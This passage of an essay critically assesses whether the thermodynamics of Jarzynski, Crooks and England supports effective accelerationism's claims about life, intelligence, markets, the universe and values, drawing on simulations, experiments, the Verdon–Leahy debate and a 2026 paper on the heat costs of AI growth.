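A particle that crosses by path A loses 5kT of energy, which it releases as heat. While it is in the far state, the drive raises its energy by 10kT. It can then fall back along path B, which releases another 5kT as heat. The particle has now converted 10kT of work into heat and is back where it started, so it can repeat the cycle.

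Such cycles raise Ψ and Φ by the same amount, so they don't change the odds. The same is true of the earlier 88-to-12 example, where Ψ and Φ are both about 1.5.

Perunov and colleagues found that Ψ equals Φ for steady states in general, however fast the system dissipates. This is a problem for premise 2, because a structure that stays in the same steady state while burning fuel at a constant rate doesn't become more probable if that rate is higher.

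### What the authors warned about

Making a prediction with the equation requires the reversal probabilities, and calculating those requires the rate of every possible transition in the system. Perunov and colleagues remarked that anyone who knew all that might as well "run a fully detailed microscopic simulation and just see what happens". Nobody knows these rates for a jar of reacting chemicals, let alone anything larger.

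The exponential averages also depend on the rare low-dissipation runs that Jarzynski had warned about. Perunov and colleagues therefore averaged only over typical paths. In their example of a seed growing into a plant, the full average depends on every way the plant could turn back into a seed, while the restricted average depends only on those that look like a film of normal growth played backwards. This restriction makes the dissipation measurable, at least in principle, but the reversal probability becomes even smaller and is still unknown.

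England also warned in 2015 that a system that has absorbed work in the past won't necessarily keep absorbing it. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's voice may take in enough energy to shatter, and the shards no longer resonate. He wrote that the most likely result of driving a system is sometimes "a pile of broken shards". The equation covers dissipation on the way to an outcome, whereas premise 2 concerns futures that go on capturing more and more free energy, so premise 2 wouldn't follow even if dissipative adaptation were fully established.

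These qualifications were harder to find in the early publicity. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Physics Theory of Life* (2014), England said that the more likely outcomes would be "the ones that absorbed and dissipated more energy", but didn't mention reversal probabilities. He also suggested that Darwinian evolution might be "a special case of a more general phenomenon", which is very close to premise 3.

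Early on, Quanta Magazine reported that physicists generally accepted England's mathematics but considered his interpretation unproven. Alexander Grosberg of New York University praised "a very brave and very important step", while Eugene Shakhnovich of Harvard, who had supervised England when he was an undergraduate, found the ideas promising but "extremely speculative". Mara Prentiss, also at Harvard, proposed comparing mutant cells to see whether those that dissipate more also replicate faster.

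### Simulations and experiments

The main early tests were computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) described Jordan Horowitz and England's simulation of a soup of 25 chemicals. Outside energy sources pushed some of the reactions, and the strength of the push varied abruptly with the concentrations, so only special mixtures could draw much energy. Horowitz and England chose the initial concentrations, reaction rates and pattern of pushes at random, then ran each network until it settled.

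Many networks settled into ordinary equilibrium. But the networks reached rare states of extreme forcing four times as often as expected, and the forcing in those states was in the 99th percentile of what was possible. This is evidence that driven chemistry can reach such states more often than chance would suggest, but not that it usually does. England said that the result "doesn't mean you're guaranteed to acquire that structure".

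Michael Lässig, a statistical physicist at the University of Cologne, called the study pioneering but thought it "maybe a bit early to say whether it generalizes". Other reactions in Quanta Magazine concerned its relevance to life. Sara Walker of Arizona State University said dissipation can't account for the way organisms process information, and pointed out that Jupiter's Great Red Spot is a long-lived dissipative structure too. Jeremy Gunawardena of Harvard said biologists care about the appearance of things that reproduce and whose properties affect how fast they do so. Shakhnovich had hardened his view, and dismissed any link to biology as "pure and shameless speculations".

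The other simulation, in Kachman, Owen and England's *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (2017), let particles form and break bonds under a periodic force. The particles tended to assemble into structures that resonated with the force, and the extra work these structures absorbed helped to stabilise them. The same team also found a case like the wine glass, in which high absorption had driven an irreversible change but the resulting states were "less capable of absorbing work than their predecessors" (quoted in Marsh, *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, 2022).

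The laboratory evidence that England collected in 2015 came from other groups, whose results he reinterpreted:

- Forty conducting beads in oil, under a high voltage, tended to gather into branching structures that dissipated energy faster than the random arrangements they started from.
- Silver nanoparticles under laser light formed clumps 50 to 100 nanometres across. The wavelength to which they responded most strongly shifted towards the laser's wavelength of 1,064 nanometres.
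- Shaking a mixture of self-assembling fibres broke the longer ones, which exposed more ends for growth. This allowed a type made of six-unit rings to compete with a type made of seven-unit rings that normally grew faster.

England claimed only "tentative support" from the silver particles. He gave no reversal probabilities for any of the three experiments, so they can't separate the effect of dissipation from the effect of some states being easier to reach. The beads nevertheless show that matter can move towards faster dissipation, while the shattered glass shows that it doesn't always do so. Predicting which will happen requires the details of the system.

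Recent work has extended the idea to quantum systems. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (Ganascini, Lopes da Silva and Valente, 2025) models a single photon hitting two linked sites, which are loosely inspired by the structures that capture light in photosynthesis. "Self-organisation" here means that the system reliably ends in one particular low-energy state. In most conditions, but not all, the best self-organisation required the most absorbed work.

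The exception, where more absorption clearly accompanies a worse result, arises when the link between the sites is of intermediate strength and the photon has an almost exact frequency. According to the formulas of Ganascini and colleagues, a photon halfway between the model's two resonant frequencies brings the system to the target state with near certainty. At either resonance, the system absorbs 20% more work but reaches the target only 80% of the time. The extra work goes into quantum coherence, a linkage between the two excited states, and does not help the system reach its target. The model is small, idealised and at zero temperature, so it is weak evidence about warm chemistry.

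### Maximum entropy production as a law

Premise 2 is closer to an older proposal, the law of maximum entropy production, according to which a system away from equilibrium takes whichever available path produces entropy fastest, within the constraints on it. Perunov and colleagues distinguished their result from such principles because theirs depends on the history of dissipation and subtracts a term for fluctuations. Ilya Prigogine had also shown that, near equilibrium, the steady state of a driven system is the one with the lowest rate of entropy production.

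The proposal still has defenders. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, tested it with silver particles suspended in alcohol. Each vial held two electrodes 6 millimetres apart, and a resistor in series with the voltage source limited the current. When the voltage was high enough, the particles linked into a conducting path, which generated heat as current flowed.

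When Han and colleagues connected two vials in parallel, usually only one formed such a path, and entropy production in the other stayed near zero. They take this as confirmation that the path with the highest entropy production survives. They also suggest that the law drives civilisations to use ever more energy, which is a large extrapolation from an experiment on two vials of silver.

Their own explanation of the competition makes a new law seem unnecessary. Once a path forms in one vial, the voltage across both vials falls, leaving too little for a path to form in the other. Ordinary circuit theory predicts this. It also predicts that if the vials were in series, the first path would raise the voltage across the other vial and help a second path form.

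Han and colleagues acknowledge that physicists still debate the principle heavily and do not generally accept it. Some have published counterexamples, which its supporters say fall outside its scope. The dispute arises partly because different versions of the principle refer to the entropy of different things. In the silver experiment, the heat produced inside the conducting path peaks when the path's resistance equals that of the series resistor. At that point, the whole circuit produces half its maximum possible heat. As the path's resistance falls further, the circuit's total heat output keeps rising while the heat produced in the path falls.

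## Whether the argument extends to intelligence, the universe and values

Premise 4 applies dissipative adaptation to minds, firms and markets. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord describe intelligence as the same principle working on a shorter timescale, because it lets an organism find patterns that help it acquire resources. This is a plausible account of why intelligence is useful, but natural selection already explains that. An animal that can predict where to find food eats more and leaves more offspring.

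Intelligence would count as dissipative adaptation in England's sense only if brains that predict well arose because the route to them reliably absorbed and dissipated more work than the route to brains that predict badly. The two kinds of brain would also need similar energies and reversal probabilities, since in the equation that Perunov and colleagues derived, differences in these could outweigh the difference in dissipation. The Notes do not try to show that either condition holds. For a company, it is hard even to identify the drive.

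### Prediction and waste heat

The best-known physical result about prediction seems at first to count against premise 4. In 2012 Susanne Still, Crooks and two colleagues showed that a system wastes energy if it stores useless information about its surroundings:

$$I_{mem} - I_{pred} \;\le\; \frac{\langle W_{diss}\rangle}{kT}$$

I_mem is the system's information about the present state of its surroundings, I_pred is its information about their next state, and W_diss is the dissipated work. Suppose a molecular device stores one bit, recording which of two equally common states its surroundings are in. If the next state is random, the bit doesn't help to predict it, and the device must dissipate at least 0.69kT per step. If the surroundings stay the same 90% of the time, about half the bit helps to predict the next state, and the minimum falls to 0.33kT.

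So better prediction goes with a *lower* minimum dissipation. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation*, asked how a law that favours dissipation could produce efficient predictors. The proposed answer starts with a store of free energy that nothing can tap. A structure that opens a channel to it raises total dissipation, however efficient the structure is, because the energy would otherwise stay unused. But the structure must use part of the flow for its own upkeep. If upkeep takes 10 units of power, the structure needs an efficiency of 10% when the flow could supply 100 units, and about 83% when it could supply only 12.

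Ueltzhöffer expects the second situation to become common as structures feed on other structures. The Sun burns hydrogen, life on Earth feeds on sunlight, and further layers feed on that life, each with less energy available than the one before. If the energy source also varies in a way that makes anticipation useful, the structures that survive should be ones that predict its changes.

This is the most favourable physics for premise 4, and it removes the apparent contradiction. But the argument is verbal, and the 2012 inequality isn't enough to establish it. A stone stores almost no information about its surroundings, so it satisfies the inequality without predicting anything. Efficiency leads to prediction only where a structure needs a memory to obtain its energy. Ueltzhöffer therefore proposed testing the idea in simulations with an energy store that changes over time, a very large range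 of possible structures, and barely enough available work to sustain one.

Ueltzhöffer, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks*, simulated the part of the argument about efficiency. Their network had a plentiful chemical, a scarce one, and three competitors that each promoted their own production. Whichever competitor dominated opened a channel from the plentiful chemical to the scarce one and diverted some of the flow to maintain itself. The three differed only in how efficiently they did so. They ran 4,000 simulations at a range of supply levels, starting a quarter of them near each of the network's four candidate steady states (one dominated by each competitor and one dominated by none). As they lowered the supply, the least efficient competitor was the first that could no longer dominate, and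 the most efficient was the last.

The competitors in this network don't predict anything, and Ueltzhöffer and colleagues set their differences in efficiency by hand. They also identified a large exception to the idea that each layer has less to live on. In a food web, plants concentrate the energy of sunlight into sugars and fats, and herbivores concentrate it again, so a carnivore has a richer source than a plant. They did not calculate how likely the network was to reach any of the steady states, which is what premise 2 is about.

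### Markets and Fisher's theorem

When the Notes turn to markets, the supporting theorem is no longer thermodynamic. Jezos and bayeslord cite Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which they give as the statement that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A simple version takes three lines. Let each type i make up a share p_i of a population and grow at a fixed rate f_i, and let f̄ be the average growth rate. A type's share rises if it grows faster than average:

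$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Multiplying by f_i and adding up over all types gives

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i p_i f_i^2 - \bar f^{\,2} = \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

If two firms of equal size grow at 2% and 6% a year, their average growth rate is 4% and rises by 0.04 percentage points a year. (Fisher's own theorem concerns inherited differences in organisms and counts only part of the variance.) The derivation doesn't involve energy, temperature or entropy. It would hold under quite different physics, so it can't show that markets are a case of dissipative adaptation.

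The theorem also gives weaker support for free markets than it appears to. As the faster firm takes over, selection uses up the variance in growth rates, and average growth eventually stops rising. The theorem doesn't explain where new variety comes from, or guarantee that growth rates stay fixed when the environment changes. "Fitness" here means only growth rate, so tumour cells can have high fitness.

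Competition between firms is also hard to treat as competition to dissipate. A haulier that halves the fuel it burns per delivery can undercut its rivals while producing less entropy per delivery. Lower prices may lead people to ship so many more goods that total fuel use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Whether this happens depends on how demand responds to price, which thermodynamics does not determine.

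### A tree, two planets and the universe

The claim about the universe depends on whether England's equation applies at that scale and, if it does, whether life makes much difference to the total. An essay on LessWrong accepts England's derivation and tests it on progressively larger systems.

The smallest is a tree growing in dark soil. The soil absorbs sunlight and turns it into heat. The tree stores a little of the light's energy as sugar, but that energy also becomes heat eventually, when the tree burns the sugar or rots. A square metre that absorbs 1,000 watts of sunlight at 20 °C produces a little over 3 joules per kelvin of entropy each second, whether it is leaf or soil.

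One commenter objected that a tree dissipates more than bare ground. The essay's author replied that it depends on the colour of the soil and the efficiency of the plant, which seems right. A tree on pale sand probably absorbs more light than the sand would, while a tree on wet black peat could absorb more or less than the peat. Another commenter suggested drawing the boundary 100 metres above the ground, where sunlight passes straight through the air and anything that absorbed it would increase dissipation. The dissipation term would favour structure there, but forests don't usually form at that height because the other terms matter too.

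The essay's seed example is weaker. The author argued that a seed that dies and rots is easier to reverse than one that becomes a tree, so the reversal term should make the dead seed more likely. A commenter pointed out that a good seed in good soil nearly always grows. The reversal probabilities of both outcomes are far too small to estimate, and intuition about which is smaller gives the wrong forecast.

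Mercury has 0.38 times the Earth's radius but receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre, so it intercepts about as much in total. It turns that light into heat without any life, which shows that dissipating a lot of energy isn't enough to produce life. However, this example compares two different planets, whereas England's equation compares two possible futures of the same one. For the Earth, those would be a living planet and a dead one under the same Sun. The dead one would still absorb sunlight and radiate heat, and the difference in entropy production would come mainly from how clouds, ice and vegetation change the amount of light reflected.

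The equation does not apply to the universe as a whole, because Perunov and colleagues assumed an outside drive. The horizon of an accelerating universe, beyond which nothing can return, may act as an extremely cold heat bath, but physicists know of no outside force that supplies the universe with fresh free energy. In this respect the universe resembles England's closed flask of broth, where growth stops when the fuel runs out.

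Many parts of the universe do have a drive, as the Earth has the Sun, and the theory can be applied to each of them separately. But "the universe exponentially favors" refers to the whole universe, and extending the result from the parts to the whole requires knowing how many of them have the right chemistry.

### Black holes

Even if the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, life would not be the likeliest beneficiary. A civilisation can raise entropy by catching starlight that would otherwise stream off into space and re-emitting it at a much lower temperature. Black holes do far better. The entropy of a black hole that does not spin is

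$$S = \frac{4\pi G M^2}{\hbar c}\,k$$

where M is its mass, G the gravitational constant, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For one solar mass this comes to about 10⁷⁷ k. Because the mass is squared, merging two black holes creates entropy. Two of three solar masses have 9 + 9 = 18 times the entropy of a one-solar-mass hole, and a single hole of six solar masses has 36 times. The merger therefore adds about 2 × 10⁷⁸ k. (Energy lost as gravitational waves and the spin of the final hole would bring this down to about 10⁷⁸ k.)

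A civilisation that used the whole output of a galaxy, about 10³⁷ watts, and released it as heat at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, would produce entropy at a rate of power divided by temperature, or about 3 × 10⁵⁹ k per second. To match the simple figure for that one merger, it would have to run for roughly 200 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe. If it steered two such holes apart to protect an inhabited planet, it would probably prevent more entropy than it ever produced.

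Growing bacteria also produces far less entropy than dropping the same mass into a black hole. England's figure for *E. coli* was about 3 × 10¹¹ k per division, and a cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so growing a kilogram of bacteria produces around 3 × 10²⁶ k. Dropping a kilogram of anything into a black hole of three solar masses produces about 3 × 10⁴⁷ k.

Some defenders of e/acc reply that what matters is the *rate* at which free energy is used up. This doesn't help, because the final merger of two small black holes takes a fraction of a second. Another reply is that life may be a local maximum. The Earth would have more entropy as a black hole, but the barrier to becoming one is enormous, so a living planet could be the most dissipative state it can reach. The essay's author granted that this might hold for a planet. But the argument then depends on where the barriers are, and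 premise 2 was supposed to make those details unnecessary.

Supporters of e/acc can still reply that they care about free energy that something *captures and uses*, and nobody captures any from a black-hole merger. That is reasonable, but the exponent in Crooks's theorem includes entropy however it arises. The Notes switch between captured energy and entropy. Where Jezos and bayeslord invoke the theorem, they write that matter converts free energy "to more entropy". In the sentence about the "will of the universe", they write that civilisations convert it "to utility", a word with no definition in thermodynamics.

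### From "likely" to "good"

Premise 5 adds that people should help the process along. Verdon made this step most openly in December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He said thermodynamic adaptation "got us here" and "that process is good and we should keep it going". If the physics were right, it would support only the claim about how we got here. The claim that we should keep the process going needs a further premise, such as that whatever produced us is good. That premise isn't credible as it stands, because evolution produced humans partly through the deaths of most of their ancestors' children.

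A reader of the Notes made the point in a comment with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor explains that her death is the will of the universe and that her body's nitrogen and phosphorus will nourish younger organisms. The doctor may be right about nutrient cycles, but that gives no reason to withhold treatment.

Verdon used gravity as a comparison, since people have to obey it whether or not they believe in it. But people who accept gravity don't feel obliged to help things fall. They use their knowledge of it to get what they want, for example by building stairs and parachutes.

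The comparison also raises the question of why an inevitable trend would need a movement behind it. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the claim is only statistical and that civilisation is "not on stiff rails". This is a sensible answer, since a tendency can depend on what people choose to do. But if human choices can change the outcome, the tendency no longer shows that resisting it is futile. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, Verdon called progress "inevitable", tied it to the second law, and said its opponents "don't actually have the power to stop progress". In the same interview, he warned that a world government could stifle it.

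A better argument in the same interview has the slogan "accelerate or die". Groups that adopt new technology outcompete groups that refuse it, so anyone who wants their family, company or ideas to last should adopt it too. This avoids the jump from fact to value because it starts from something people already want, and it doesn't need the Crooks theorem. It does need evidence that faster development makes that particular family, company or set of ideas more likely to survive. The Notes are not reassuring on this point, since they describe e/acc as having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Jezos and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, which they expect to be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They support this with no calculation or experiment, and nothing in England's equation refers to consciousness.

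### Free energy as a measure of value

Verdon later put less emphasis on producing entropy and more on capturing energy. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that paths which acquire free energy and dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely", and gave the example that humans produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass. The comparison is correct, but rocks are much more common than humans, so it doesn't support the claim about likelihood.

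He also proposed measuring progress by energy instead of by pleasure and suffering, which he thinks effective altruists count. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and not all its members think that only pleasure and suffering matter. He argued that maximising pleasure could end with people scrolling on their phones for ever, while energy is objective and there are "not many ways to game it". Energy is certainly easier to measure, but it is also easy to game, in the sense of raising the score without getting what the score was for. For example, an electric heater counts for as much in an empty house as in a hospital.

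By 2026 persistence had become central to Verdon's argument. He told Manifold that he wants to maximise how long civilisation lasts, and that pain and pleasure are only noisy signals of the chances of survival. He still called maximising free-energy capture "a much better metric for the progress of civilization". These two goals can differ. A granite boulder lasts for hundreds of millions of years and captures almost no energy, while a forest fire releases a great deal of it and is over in a week. Verdon would presumably reply that a complex system has to capture energy in order to last. That is true of organisms, but past a certain point using more energy can shorten a system's life, and measuring free-energy capture doesn't show where that point is.

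He linked persistence to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-authored the 2021 simulation, and said that he was preparing papers with researchers from Friston's school. Friston's theory holds that organisms survive by minimising a quantity called free energy, which here is a statistical measure of how badly an organism's internal model fits what it senses. The formula resembles the thermodynamic one, but an organism that minimises this quantity is reducing surprise, not using up fuel. Any link between reducing surprise and using up fuel needs a separate argument, of the kind Ueltzhöffer began.

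### The debate over vacuum decay

In MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), Verdon debated Connor Leahy, a prominent AI safety advocate, for about three hours. One topic was vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light, releasing a vast amount of energy and destroying everything it reached.

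According to a viewer's notes on LessWrong, *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, Verdon said that e/acc aims to maximise free energy, not entropy, and Leahy asked whether it should then want to set off vacuum decay. The viewer thought the question was in bad faith, because any goal looks monstrous when taken to an extreme. By the same reasoning, a person who wants to halt AI development would have to welcome human extinction, which would halt it too. A commenter answered that halting AI is a temporary means to something else, whereas Verdon seemed to equate growth with the good itself.

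The commenter's distinction seems right. If growth is good because it gives people longer and better lives, Verdon can reject vacuum decay at once, but then his argument rests on human welfare, and the physics only helps show how to promote it. If growth in energy use is good in itself, because the universe favours it, he has no obvious grounds for excluding vacuum decay. He could say that energy nobody can harness doesn't count, but someone would then have to decide what counts as harnessing it, and for whose purposes.

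According to the same notes, Leahy offered friendship as something he values apart from growth, and Verdon replied that people like friendship because they evolved to. Leahy objected that this confuses "is" with "ought", but the viewer disagreed. Verdon's answer probably explains correctly where the feeling comes from, but it gives no reason to rank growth above friendship, since evolution would explain a taste for growth equally well.

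### Physicists and a 2026 restatement

Jarzynski, Crooks and England all published their results before e/acc existed, so none of their papers endorses the Notes' use of them. The physicist Hsu is openly sympathetic. He suggested to Verdon on Manifold that one could see a natural evolution towards more complexity and intelligence, and that visiting aliens might judge a civilisation by how much of its star's energy it had captured. He did not derive either idea from a theorem.

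Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, also make a thermodynamic case for AI growth. They call the growth of complex systems one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe" and consider halting it contrary to the nature of life. They base this on Prigogine's work on dissipative structures and on the "Constructal Law", a proposal that nature favours systems through which energy flows more easily. They do not cite Jarzynski, Crooks or England.

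They nevertheless recommend nearly the opposite of premise 5. All the energy that computers use ends up as heat, and Zhu and Zhu argue that the Earth can shed only a limited amount of heat before its ecosystems fail. They describe four paths and label one accelerationist because it puts every saving from AI into more computing until heat output is just below that limit. They reject this path as too fragile because one unforeseen shock could push the planet over the limit. They would let AI expand only as fast as it cuts waste elsewhere, and hold humanity's total heat output at or below its present level.
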